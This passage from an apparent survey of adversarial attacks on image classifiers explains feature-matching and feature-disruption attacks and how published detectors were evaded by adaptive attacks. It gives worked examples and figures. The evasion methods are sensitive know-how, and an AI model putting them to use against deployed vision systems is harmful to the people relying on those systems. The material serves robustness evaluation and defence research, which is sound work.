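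In both conditions, the label changed for about 80% of images, whether or not to the target. The choice of target therefore affected the targeted success rate much more than the number of errors. These averages mix weak one-step attacks with strong ones, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to any particular attack. But a defence paper that reports only resistance to attacks aimed at distant or least-likely classes is using the test on which its method will look best.

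For many systems, several wrong labels are dangerous but not all of them. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Robustness*, imagine an attacker who wants cars to brake suddenly. The attacker could make a 120 km/h sign read as a stop sign, a no-entry sign or a 30 km/h limit, but making it read as 100 km/h would be useless. Each true class s has its own set T_s of harmful labels, and the attack succeeds if the predicted label is in T_s. A set with one member gives the label-targeted goal, and a set with every wrong label gives the untargeted goal. If the attacker searches well enough, robust accuracy for T_s therefore lies between robust accuracy for the untargeted goal and for any single target in T_s.

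This handles the objection about dog breeds better than random targets do, because an evaluator can leave similar breeds out of T_s and still let the attacker take the easiest of the remaining mistakes. Lin and colleagues found that models with similar scores on the usual measures could differ greatly on the group-based one. The most thorough way to compute it is to run a targeted attack for every label in the group. They also propose two losses that cover the group in a single run, which achieve similar success and reduce computation by a factor of up to the number of labels. These losses found up to 15 times as many adversarial examples as targeting one random label from the group with the same effort.

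Their definition also covers goals that no single image can satisfy. In one scenario, a bank vault opens only when a face recognition system identifies three different members of staff, so a gang of burglars must successfully impersonate three employees and can choose who impersonates whom. Attackers who first estimated which pairings of burglar and employee were most likely to succeed needed up to 99% fewer attempts than with random pairings. Adversarial training aimed at these particular confusions gave up to 3.52 times the robustness of existing defences on the group-based measure, with similar accuracy on unaltered faces.

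## Attacks aimed at internal features

The losses in the previous section all depend on the logits. Sabour and colleagues instead defined the loss of their feature-matching attack at an earlier layer of the network.

### Matching the features of a guide

Let φ_k(x) be the features of an image x at layer k. Given a source image x and a guide g, the attack looks for the altered image x′ that solves

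minimise ‖φ_k(x′) − φ_k(g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖_∞ < δ

Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from earlier gradients and accepts a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. PGD also works. Apart from a constant factor, the gradient is

J(x′)ᵀ (φ_k(x′) − φ_k(g))

where the Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel. A label attack uses the same matrix. If layer k is the last one before the logits, each logit is z_i = w_i · φ_k(x′) + b_i, with a weight vector w_i and a constant b_i for each class. The gradient of z_t − z_y is then J(x′)ᵀ(w_t − w_y).

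Both attacks therefore convert a direction in feature space into a change in pixels. In the label attack, the weights fix that direction, so the attack has no end point and can continue until the budget runs out. The feature attack instead follows the vector from the current features to the guide's, which shrinks to zero as the two converge.

The attacker chooses a layer k, a guide image and a budget δ. If k were 0, the features would be the pixels themselves, and matching them would mean turning the source into the guide, which would exceed the budget. Layers nearer the output discard more detail, so more images share roughly the same features there. Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier with 154,587 input values and 4,096 features in its last hidden layer, FC7. At FC7 and several lower layers, δ = 10 on the 0–255 scale worked for most images with hardly any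 visible distortion. Only layers close to the input needed a larger budget.

Sabour and colleagues mostly chose their guides at random from photographs that the network classified correctly, and they did not search for the best guide for each source. An attacker who only wants a wrong label could try many guides and keep any that worked, just as the multi-targeted attack tries many labels.

### How close the features get

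On 100 random pairs of photographs, with FC7 as the layer and δ = 10, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 cases and the source's label in none. On several other networks, including GoogLeNet and two trained on pictures of scenes, the altered image got the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

To measure the match, Sabour and colleagues divided the feature distance between the altered image and the guide by the feature distance between the source and the guide. A ratio of 1 means no progress, and 0 means identical features. They also repeated the attack on copies of CaffeNet with random weights. In some copies, they adjusted the weights so that the weight vectors within a layer were orthogonal, or at right angles to one another.

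| δ | FC7, trained | FC7, random orthogonal weights | FC7, random weights | Conv2 (second convolutional layer), trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

At FC7, the attack typically removes nearly nine-tenths of the distance at δ = 10. It rarely fails outright. Even at δ = 5, more than 80% of the distance remained in only 0.1% of more than 20,000 pairs.

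Because a ratio of 0.12 could be a large distance in a space where natural images lie close together, Sabour and colleagues compared the remaining gap with the distances between natural photographs. The altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour, and much closer to it than images of the guide's class usually are to their own nearest neighbours. In 71% of CaffeNet pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours among the training images, and in 95% they shared at least two. For GoogLeNet the figures were 87% and 100%. The altered images had also moved well away from their sources, with only 8% closer to their source than the average distance between two images of the source's class.

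They then tested whether the altered images were outliers among the guide's neighbours. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours and compared how well it fitted the altered image, the other five neighbours, and natural images slightly further away. The altered image fitted about as well as the natural ones. Images from a label attack did not fit the Gaussian around their own nearest neighbour, and were often some distance from that neighbour.

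The feature attack also changed which units were active more than the label attack did. In CaffeNet, a unit is active if its output is above zero. Of the FC7 units that were active for either the source or the altered image, 39% were active for both after a label attack, but only 12% after a feature attack. In the fifth convolutional layer, the figures were 70% and 33%. Part of this difference probably comes from the size of the change to the image. The label attack, from Szegedy and colleagues, searches for the smallest change that gives the wrong label, while the feature attack can make any change up to a fixed limit.

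### Linearity, random weights and failures

Feature matching must rely on the network's curvature, with the Jacobian changing as the image moves. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source, φ_k(x) + J(x)(x′ − x), the distance to the guide never fell below 80% of its starting value. The popular explanation of adversarial examples proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues, that networks are so linear that many tiny pixel changes add up along one direction, therefore does not account for feature matching. An attack that took a single large gradient step towards the guide's features also produced images that fitted in poorly among natural ones.

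The results on random weights are harder to interpret. An untrained copy of CaffeNet allows almost the same match at FC7 as the trained one, so the architecture must contribute to the vulnerability. Having 154,587 adjustable pixel values to set 4,096 features with may help the attacker, but dimension alone doesn't predict the ratios. The attack gets no closer at the normalisation layer after Conv2 than at Conv2 itself, although the normalisation layer has less than a quarter as many features. It gets closer at the third convolutional layer, which has more features than the normalisation layer.

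The attack fails in some settings. On LeNet, a small network for low-resolution images, it worked for some handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, but others needed such a large budget that traces of the guide became visible. On a copy of CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, matching the logits was easy, but at FC7 the optimiser often stopped far from the guide. Sabour and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had distorted FC7, so that straight-line distance no longer measured similarity well. When a feature match fails against a defence, the reason may therefore only be that the layer or distance measure was a poor choice.

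### From a feature match to the guide's label

Identical features always give the same label, but the attack only brings them close. How close they must be to guarantee the same label depends on two properties of the classifier head, the part of the network above layer k. One is its margin at the guide, the amount by which the winning logit exceeds the runner-up. The other is its Lipschitz constant L, which means that feature vectors a distance r apart give logit vectors at most L·r apart.

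Suppose first that the head is a single linear layer. Let c be the label that the network gives the guide, and let r = ‖φ_k(x′) − φ_k(g)‖ be the distance that remains after the attack. For any other class i,

z_c(x′) − z_i(x′) = [z_c(g) − z_i(g)] + (w_c − w_i) · (φ_k(x′) − φ_k(g))

The last term can be no lower than −‖w_c − w_i‖·r, because the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths in size. Class c therefore still wins at x′ if, for every other class i,

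r < [z_c(g) − z_i(g)] / ‖w_c − w_i‖

The right-hand side is the distance from the guide's features to the boundary between classes c and i. Under this condition, x′ must lie inside the largest ball around the guide that crosses no boundary.

If the head has several layers, a similar condition holds, r < M / (√2·L), where M is the margin at the guide. The factor √2 comes from comparing two logits, because one can fall while the other rises. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved both conditions for changes to a network's input, to guarantee that no small change to an image could alter its label. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, restates the argument. Applied to the head alone, with the guide's features at the centre, the same condition guarantees that the attack succeeds.

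For a head with many layers, the guarantee is usually much too conservative. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L, but the layers rarely all stretch the same direction by their maximum amount. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their computed bound for one ordinarily trained network was about 40 times the true constant. The guide's label will therefore often appear long before the inequality guarantees it.

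The derivation also shows that a defence would have to act on the layers below k, where more smoothness limits how far the features can move. If φ_k has Lipschitz constant L_φ, a change of ℓ_2 norm ‖x′ − x‖ moves the features by at most L_φ·‖x′ − x‖, so the attacker cannot reach a guide further away than that. Making the head smoother helps the attacker, because it widens the ball around the guide.

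The label c in these formulas is the one the network gives the guide, which may be wrong. A more recent test on medical images used the guide's true label instead. In *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of attack on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease with 81.3% accuracy. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.02, accuracy fell to between 5% and 6%, and the network gave the altered image the guide's true grade about 75% of the time.

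Shams and colleagues attribute the missing quarter mainly to the classifier's own errors, since they matched the features closely. That is plausible, because a network that misclassifies nearly a fifth of ordinary photographs will misclassify some guides, and a perfect match would reproduce the mistake. But the matches were not perfect. The cosine similarity between the altered image's features and the guide's (1 for vectors in the same direction) averaged 0.84. Two vectors of equal length with that similarity are more than half that length apart, so some altered images may have landed outside the guide's ball.

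The source image hardly seems to matter. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, a 2024 paper on several kinds of transformer, matched the features of chosen photographs even when starting from random noise.

### Why a label does not bring the features with it

Matching labels, however, does not imply matching features. The feature vectors that a linear head assigns to one class usually fill an unbounded region, and a label attack may end anywhere in it. CaffeNet has 1,000 classes, so the differences between its logits depend on at most 999 independent directions in its 4,096-dimensional feature space. A change along any of the remaining 3,097 directions leaves every class probability unchanged. Two images can therefore have the same probability for every class even when their features are far apart.

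Experiments suggest that label attacks can leave internal features similar to those of the original image. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019) reconstructed images from the features of photographs that PGD had altered to change the label, and the results closely resembled reconstructions from the unaltered photographs. On ResNet-152, a deep ImageNet classifier, PGD with the margin loss changed the label of almost every image, but the features just before the logits still had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to those of the original.

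A label attack moves the features somewhat towards the target class. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the feature distance from most adversarial images to real images of the target class was smaller than the average distance between the original and target classes. This is a much lower standard than having the same nearest neighbours as a particular guide image.

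### Other statistics of the matched layer

The bound on the label used nothing special about logits. Let s be any number computed from the features at layer k, with Lipschitz constant L_s. Then

|s(φ_k(x′)) − s(φ_k(g))| ≤ L_s·r

so a close match fixes s as well. For example, a defender might measure how far an input's features lie from the average features of its predicted class. That distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because moving a point by r can't change its distance to a fixed point by more than r. The average distance to the three nearest training images also has a constant of 1. Sabour and colleagues ranked their altered images by this average, and their finding that the images ranked close to the guides is roughly what the inequality predicts.

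Suppose a detector accepts an input when s is at most a threshold τ, and the guide's score is well below τ. The detector also accepts the altered image if r ≤ (τ − s(φ_k(g))) / L_s. The attacker needs such a guide and a small enough r, but doesn't need the gradient of s and may not even know which statistic the defender uses. If there are several detectors on the same layer, r must satisfy the inequality for each of them. Researchers have used feature matching in this way against Openmax, a replacement for the softmax that can reject unfamiliar inputs.

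The inequality is weak when L_s is large. Some detectors divide the distance along each direction by how much natural images vary in it, so a tiny mismatch can produce a huge score where natural images hardly vary. Discontinuous statistics have no finite L_s. One example is the label of the nearest training image, which can change after an arbitrarily small movement. Matching a guide may still work against detectors that use such statistics, but the inequality doesn't guarantee it.

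### Layers below the match

The argument applies only to quantities computed from layer k or the layers above it. Many different activations at a lower layer can produce the same features at layer k, so an image that matches the guide at FC7 may still resemble its source at lower layers.

Sabour and colleagues saw this when they reconstructed images from several layers. Reconstructions from lower layers looked more like the source, and those from higher layers looked more like the guide. In most cases the resemblance to the guide began at the layer the attack had targeted. They also found that the percentage of active units the altered image shared with its source fell with depth, from 78% in the first convolutional layer to 60% in the third, 33% in the fifth and 12% at FC7.

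A defender could therefore look for disagreement between layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built a defence on the similar observation that when a label attack made a classifier classify a dog as a car, the intermediate layers still produced mostly dog-like features. The defence attaches a small classifier to each of several layers and combines the predictions with a rule designed to stop any one layer from dominating. It also feeds the network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. The paper reports accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with an ℓ_∞ budget of 8/255.

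Later attacks reduced accuracy well below these figures. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence from its published code and measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 with AutoAttack. They found that the rule for combining layers was masking the gradients, so they replaced it with a plain average, attacked that version while averaging gradients over the random noise, and ran the resulting images through the original defence. Accuracy fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, on 100 test images from each.

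An attack that ignores the intermediate layers does leave traces of the source there, as originally observed, but an attacker who includes those layers in the loss can remove enough of the traces to change the combined prediction. In a feature-targeted attack, the attacker can do the equivalent by matching a lower layer, or several layers at once. This makes the match less accurate, as the ratios of 0.66 at CaffeNet's second convolutional layer and 0.12 at FC7 suggest. How much evidence of the source must survive within a given perturbation budget depends on the network.

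### Where three attacks land

A toy network has two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and two classes. The dog logit exceeds the cat logit by 2φ₁ + φ₂ − 6. The source image is a cat at (0, 0), where this margin is −6. Five natural dog images have features (4.0, 1.0), (4.2, 0.8), (3.7, 1.3), (4.3, 1.3) and (3.8, 0.6). Their average is (4.0, 1.0), and all five lie within 0.45 of it. To keep the geometry simple, each feature depends on one pixel at the same scale, and the budget lets the attacker move each feature by up to 5.

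| Attack | Lands at | Dog margin | Distance to the average dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label attack, smallest ℓ_2 change | (2.4, 1.2) | just above 0 | 1.6 |
| Label attack, highest confidence | (5.0, 5.0) | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Feature-targeted, guide at (4.2, 0.8) | (4.2, 0.8) | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The smallest-change attack takes the shortest path to the line 2φ₁ + φ₂ = 6 and stops just past it, between the two classes. The high-confidence attack raises the margin as far as the budget allows. Increasing either feature raises the margin, so the attack ends at the corner of the allowed region, far beyond the natural dogs and with a margin more than twice that of any of them. Only the feature-targeted attack ends among the natural points, because it aims for one of them.

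A detector that rejects any input classified as a dog if it lies more than 0.6 from the average dog would catch both label attacks but accept the feature-targeted one. A defender who tested it only with standard label attacks would conclude that it works very well. A detector that rejected only inputs with unusually small margins would do worse, since the high-confidence attack would pass it easily.

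With a tighter budget, a feature-targeted attack can get the label it wants and still fail to pass the detector. If the attacker can move each feature by at most 3, the attack stops at (3.0, 0.8), which is 1.2 from the guide. The guide's margin is 3.2 and the weight difference (2, 1) has length √5, so any point within 3.2/√5 ≈ 1.43 of the guide is sure to be labelled "dog". The network classifies the altered image as "dog", with a margin of 0.8. But the image is 1.02 from the average dog, and the detector rejects it. To be sure of passing, it would have had to come within about 0.32 of the guide.

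The example leaves out adaptive label attacks, which would add the detector to the loss and could also reach the dogs' features. Feature matching reaches them without a separate loss term for each component of the defence.

### Disrupting features without a guide

Some attacks use no guide and aim only to move an image's features away from their original values, so the guarantee above no longer applies. In the toy network, if each feature can move by up to 5, the farthest points an attacker can reach from the cat at (0, 0) are four equally distant corners, but only (5, 5) changes the label. Attacks of this kind therefore need some rule about which changes are likely to do damage.

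Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, tried to overload the network. They looked for a single pattern of noise that would fool a classifier on most images, without using any images to find it. They fed the noise δ to the network on its own and minimised

−log( l̄₁(δ) · l̄₂(δ) · … · l̄_K(δ) )

where l̄_i(δ) is the average activation at convolutional layer i, and no pixel of δ may exceed 10 on the 0–255 scale. The logarithm makes doubling a weak layer's activity worth as much as doubling a strong one's, so the optimiser can't succeed by exciting a single layer. The idea is that when an attacker adds the noise to a photograph, spurious activity at each layer confuses the next, until little of the photograph's own information reaches the output.

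The loss used by Mopuri and colleagues includes no labels or photographs, but the resulting noise changed the predicted label on 80.9% of 50,000 ImageNet validation images for CaffeNet. The rate was 56.4% for GoogLeNet and 43.6% for VGG-19, a deeper network. An earlier universal attack, which used 10,000 training images to flip labels directly, reached 93.3% on CaffeNet and 78.8% on GoogLeNet. With 4,000 images, its rate on CaffeNet fell to 55.0%, well below the 80.9% achieved without any. The image-free attack took one or two minutes to compute per network, compared with about one to four hours for the earlier method.

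Ganeshan and colleagues' Feature Disruptive Attack designs a separate change for each image. At every position in a layer, it sorts the activations of the unaltered image into those above the local average and those below it. It treats the high ones as support for the current prediction, which is only an approximation. The attack then raises

log ‖low activations‖ − log ‖high activations‖

summed over the network's layers, while the sorting stays fixed. If the activations at one position are 4, 3, 1 and 0, their average is 2, so the first two count as high, with norm 5, and the others as low, with norm 1. The expression equals log(1/5) ≈ −1.6. If the attack changes the activations to 1, 1, 3 and 4, it rises to log(5/√2) ≈ 1.3. The features that described the picture are now faint, and features of things absent from the picture are strong.

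The usual fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted label changes) does not measure this extra disruption, so Ganeshan and colleagues introduced two further measures based on the network's ranking of all the classes from most to least probable. The new label's old rank (NLOR) is the position that the new top label held before the attack, and it is low when the prediction changes only from one breed of hound to another. The old label's new rank (OLNR) is the position to which the original label falls, and it is low when that label remains among the most probable. Both are averaged over the images whose labels changed. If an attack randomly shuffled the ranking of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, both would average about 500.

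On ResNet-152, with a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale and five steps, the results were as follows.

| Attack | Fooling rate | New label's old rank | Old label's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy away from the predicted label | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| PGD, margin loss | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| PGD, towards the least likely label | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

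The margin loss causes the most errors, but they are also the mildest, typically replacing the original label with one the network already ranked near the top. Targeting the least likely label produces more unlikely labels but often leaves the original label ranked fairly high. Only the feature attack both produces a label the network had ranked low and pushes the original label far down the ranking.

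The margin loss is still the better choice here for measuring robust accuracy, because it fools the network slightly more often and robust accuracy doesn't measure how bad an error is. Ganeshan and colleagues claim that their feature attack consistently beats the others, even against defences. It also has the highest fooling rate on several networks, but not on the one trained with adversarial logit pairing. At a budget of 8/255, the margin loss fooled that network on 87.2% of images and the feature attack on 80.0%, so running only the feature attack would have overestimated the network's robustness.

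The extra damage matters most for systems that use the features, such as the captioning system mentioned earlier. Its image network started as an ordinary classifier, and Ganeshan and colleagues computed the attacks on that original classifier. The system's CIDEr score, a standard measure of agreement with human captions, fell from 103 to between 47 and 49 under label attacks, and to 4.9 under the feature attack, close to the 2.8 it scored on pure noise.

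Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, applied a simpler loss to large networks that developers reuse for many tasks. Their attack lowers the cosine similarity between the altered image's features and the original's, after subtracting the average features of natural images. The similarity is at its maximum at the original image, so in principle the loss has no gradient there and the search needs a random nudge or a rounding error to begin. Using a small version of DINOv2, a widely used network trained without labels, they compared the attack with single-task attacks at equal distortion.

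| Attack on DINOv2 | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Aimed at classification | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Aimed at segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 |
| Features of the whole image | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Features of the separate patches | 0.1 | 11.6 |

The attack on patch features does nearly as much damage to classification and segmentation (labelling every pixel with the object it belongs to) as the attacks designed for each task, without using either task's output layer. Pulfer and colleagues conclude that task-specific attacks have limited effect on other tasks, but their figures support this mainly for the segmentation attack, which left classification accuracy at 40.6%. The classification attack damaged segmentation almost as much as the attack on whole-image features did, and on a larger version of the network it did more damage. A label attack can therefore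 badly damage the features for other tasks too, though its loss does not ensure this.

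## Defences that detect or reject suspicious inputs

A system can be safe from an altered image without classifying it correctly if it uses a detector to reject suspected adversarial inputs and gives no answer for them. Many researchers turned to detectors in 2016 and 2017, after repeated failures to make networks classify adversarial images correctly. Feature matching has had some of its clearest successes against detectors, although attacks that matched no features have also defeated several of them.

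### Misclassified and accepted

Against a plain classifier, an attack within the budget succeeds once the label is wrong. A detector adds a second condition. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, write the two together as

f(x′) = t and g(x′) < 0

where t is the attacker's target class and g is the detector's score, which is negative for inputs the detector accepts. For an untargeted attack, the condition on the label becomes f(x′) ≠ y. The designers now claim that no x′ within the budget is both misclassified and accepted. One such image refutes the claim, whatever loss the attacker used.

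An attack succeeds against this kind of defence only if the same image gets a wrong label and passes the detector. Suppose an attack on 1,000 images gets a wrong label on 600 of them and gets 400 past the detector. Anywhere from 0 to 400 images could do both, so we learn little about how well the defence works from the two separate rates.

An attack's success rate also depends on how many natural inputs the detector rejects, since a detector that rejects everything is never fooled. Bryniarski and colleagues therefore report attack success with the detector's threshold set to a fixed false-positive rate (the share of natural images it rejects), usually 5%. They also use 50% as an extreme case, since a system that rejects half of its legitimate inputs is hardly usable. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, similarly note that a detector with 60% accuracy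 could be very useful if it never rejects a natural image, but worthless if most of its mistakes are false alarms.

Another common measure, the AUC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen natural one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and anything lower means the detector usually scores adversarial inputs as less suspicious than natural ones.

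Many attacks on detectors minimise a weighted sum of a label loss and the detector's score, but the image that minimises this sum can fail as an attack. Suppose the label loss is the true class's lead over the target class, and the attack succeeds only if both the lead and the detector's score are below zero. With equal weights, an altered image with a lead of −0.2 and a score of −0.1 succeeds with a total of −0.3. An image with a lead of 0.1 and a score of −5 has a lower total, −4.9, but fails because the network still classifies it correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste". A different weight may fix the problem, but the attacker doesn't know the best weight in advance, and it may change during the search. The attack by Bryniarski and colleagues instead works on whichever condition is still unmet, and adjusts each step to disturb the other as little as possible.

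Feature matching needs no such weight. If the guide has a different label and the detector accepts it, reducing the single distance between the image's features and the guide's moves the image towards meeting both conditions. The bound in the previous section gives how close the match must be when the detector computes its scores from the matched layer or above.

### The traces of a label attack

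Detectors often rely on side effects of particular attacks. Carlini and Wagner examined one that used principal component analysis, which re-expresses an image as a weighted sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across a dataset. On MNIST, adversarial digits had unusual weight on the patterns that vary least, because the attacks had made border pixels slightly positive, and those pixels are almost always exactly zero in MNIST digits. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border.

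Other traces come from the attack's objective. As in the earlier example with two features, PGD tends to produce abnormally high confidence, and an attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just across the decision boundary, where a little random noise can change the label back. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector that catches both. For the predicted class y and every other class i, it computes

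[z_y(x) − z_i(x)] − average of [z_y(x + η) − z_i(x + η)]

where η is random noise. This is the predicted class's lead on the input as it stands, minus its average lead once noise is added. The detector rejects the input if the result is above a threshold for any class i. The following numbers are invented to show how the test works, with a threshold of 2.

| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Difference |
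|---|---|---|---|
| Natural image | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | 20.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| PGD, averaged over noise | 20.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| Smallest successful change | 0.1 | −2.9 | 3.0 |
| Logits matched to a natural image | 6.0 | 4.9 | 1.1 |

The attack in the third row computes its gradient over many noisy copies of the image. The resulting images withstand noise better, but the classifier's confidence on them remains abnormal. Roth and colleagues tried this kind of attack on their own detector with little success, and reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ_∞ budget of 8/255.

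Tramèr and colleagues kept the same budget but changed the aim, using PGD to bring each altered image's logits close to those of a natural image from another class. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered images. A version of the detector that combines ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because each test needs a looser threshold to keep the overall false-positive rate the same.

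The bound on matched statistics explains why a few attacks still failed. The attack had matched the logits of x′, which alone determine the lead without noise, but it had not matched the logits of the noisy copies, which affect the lead with noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also matched the logits averaged over noise, the detector caught none of the altered images, even though it rejects some natural images by mistake. Averaging over noise had not made the ordinary PGD attack succeed, so the change of aim was essential. Hosseini and colleagues independently presented a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019).

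Strictly speaking, this attack matches logits, although Tramèr and colleagues call it a feature-level attack. The match is at the last layer, and the attack controls inner features only through the logits. Tramèr and colleagues expect it to fail if the detector protects an adversarially trained classifier, because it is hard to move such a network's logits close to those of another class.

A label attack alone can sometimes remove the trace a detector looks for. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, tested a detector called LID, which measures a property of the feature space around an input. It caught at least 72% of the images from six standard attacks. When they changed only the confidence at which one attack stops, raising it from 0 to 50, LID's detection rate dropped below 2% on all four of their models.

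### Openmax and two targets for the same loss

*Adversarial Robustness* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2017) gives the most direct comparison between an artificial target and an ordinary one. It studies Openmax, which can label an input "unknown". For each class, Openmax stores a mean activation vector, the average logit vector of that class's correctly classified training images. It uses an input's distance from these vectors to estimate how likely the input is to belong to none of the known classes. In earlier tests, Openmax corrected or rejected many adversarial images, but the attackers had computed those images on a network with an ordinary softmax.

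Rozsa and colleagues attacked GoogLeNet with each of the two final layers. Their attack reduces the squared distance between an image's logits and a target vector, and stops once the system returns the chosen class. The target was either an artificial vector, with a logit of 100 for the chosen class and −100 for the other 999, or the chosen class's mean activation vector. They tried to get each image classified as every other known class. The table shows the range of success rates across images, with the average in brackets.

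| Target | Softmax | Openmax |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial class vector | 99.0–100% (99.8%) | 64.5–91.0% (79.9%) |
| Mean activation of the class | 95.0–100% (98.3%) | 94.7–100% (98.3%) |

Openmax blocks about a fifth of the attacks that use the artificial target, but no more than softmax does when the target is the mean activation. A defender who ran only the artificial-target attack would conclude that Openmax improves robustness, but the improvement disappears when the attacker aims for logits that ordinary members of the class might have. The layer, the form of the loss and the 500-step limit were the same in all four conditions, so the difference between the two Openmax results must come from the target.

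However, the experiment used only 12 images: eight photographs, two patterned pictures produced by an earlier attack, and two images of random noise. Openmax had labelled the last four "unknown" before the attack, and they gave the lowest success rates for the mean activation. For the photographs alone, the Openmax range is 97.2% to 100%. Each image accounts for about a thousand attempts, so the significance tests that Rozsa and colleagues report are based on thousands of attempts on the same 12 images.

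Both targets are also vectors of logits, so the comparison doesn't involve a deeper layer. The altered images did not need to reach the mean activation, because the attack stopped at the first success. For example, a photograph of a stingray became a "goldfish" to which Openmax gave a probability of only 28.9%. Its logits had moved towards those of ordinary goldfish, but Openmax did not score it as a typical one. Rozsa and colleagues did not test a label loss that included Openmax's own calculation, which might also have closed the gap. They conjecture that the average of a few arbitrarily chosen images of the class would work about as well as the stored mean, in which case the attacker would not need to know Openmax's parameters.

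### A generative classifier

In 2019 Li and colleagues proposed a classifier that tries out every possible label. For each one, one network turns the input into a set of random codes, and two others try to reconstruct the input and the label from each code. Four scores measure how well this worked, and together they give the label's logit. A detector then rejects inputs whose class probabilities differ too much from the average for the predicted class. For CIFAR-10, the system takes the internal features of a pretrained VGG classifier as input, rather than pixels.

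Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four scores differed much between labels. PGD on that score alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Although this label attack ignored the detector, the detector caught only about 20% of the altered digits and 10% of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures.

Getting past the detector on those remaining images was harder. Adding the detector's measure to the loss took a lot of computation and didn't work. Tramèr and colleagues then chose a natural image of another class and matched the label scores that the system reconstructed from it, which succeeded on 99% of CIFAR-10 images. Matching the natural image's VGG features succeeded on 100%. On CIFAR-10, the generative classifier and the detector receive only the VGG features of an image, so a close match at that layer leaves them little to distinguish the altered image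 from the natural one. The VGG network that computes these features is undefended.

The result on MNIST, where the system works directly on pixels, is less informative about feature matching. Each altered digit fooled the system in about 90% of repeated runs. The random codes make the classifier unreliable, and it gets even natural digits wrong in 5% to 10% of runs. Tramèr and colleagues reached 100% when they fixed the random codes, but they used a label attack. It raised the loss on the true label and stopped at the first misclassified image that also passed the detector. Stopping early avoids the abnormal confidence that exposes ordinary PGD.

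### A detector that failed without feature matching

In 2019, Hu and colleagues proposed a detector that seems to rule out both of the usual traces of an adversarial image, which are being too close to a decision boundary and being too far from one. One test adds random noise to the input and rejects it if the class probabilities change too much, which should catch images that are too close. The other runs an attack on the input and rejects it if changing the label takes too many steps, which should catch images that are too far away. To pass both tests, an adversarial image has to be stable under noise but easy to attack, as natural images are.

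Hu and colleagues tested the detector with an adaptive attack whose loss had four terms. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could satisfy all four at once. They instead made a high-confidence adversarial image, which passes the noise test but fails the other test because its label takes too many steps to change. They then moved this image in a straight line towards the original photograph, and usually found a point on the line where the image passed both tests and still had the wrong label. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images.

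The attack only brings two numbers into their normal range. It uses no guide and has no step that makes the features resemble those of another natural image. The resulting images may well be very unusual in feature space, but the detector doesn't measure that. Feature matching is one way to get ordinary values for everything a detector might compute from a layer, but an attacker who knows what the detector computes may only need to make those values ordinary.

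A flaw in the implementation probably helped the attack. In Hu and colleagues' code for counting steps, the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient. The gradient is tiny when the network is confident and large when it is unsure, so the number of steps was a poor measure of distance from the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues think that steps of standard length would have made the defence more effective. They left a feature-matching attack on this detector as an exercise for the reader.

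### Detectors that read the inner layers

If detectors fail because they use too little information, one that reads the model's inner layers should be harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner had already tested this idea in 2017, when they attacked ten detectors from seven papers, including three that used inner layers. They tested each detector first against an attacker who didn't know about it, then against one with full knowledge. Some detectors failed against the first attacker.

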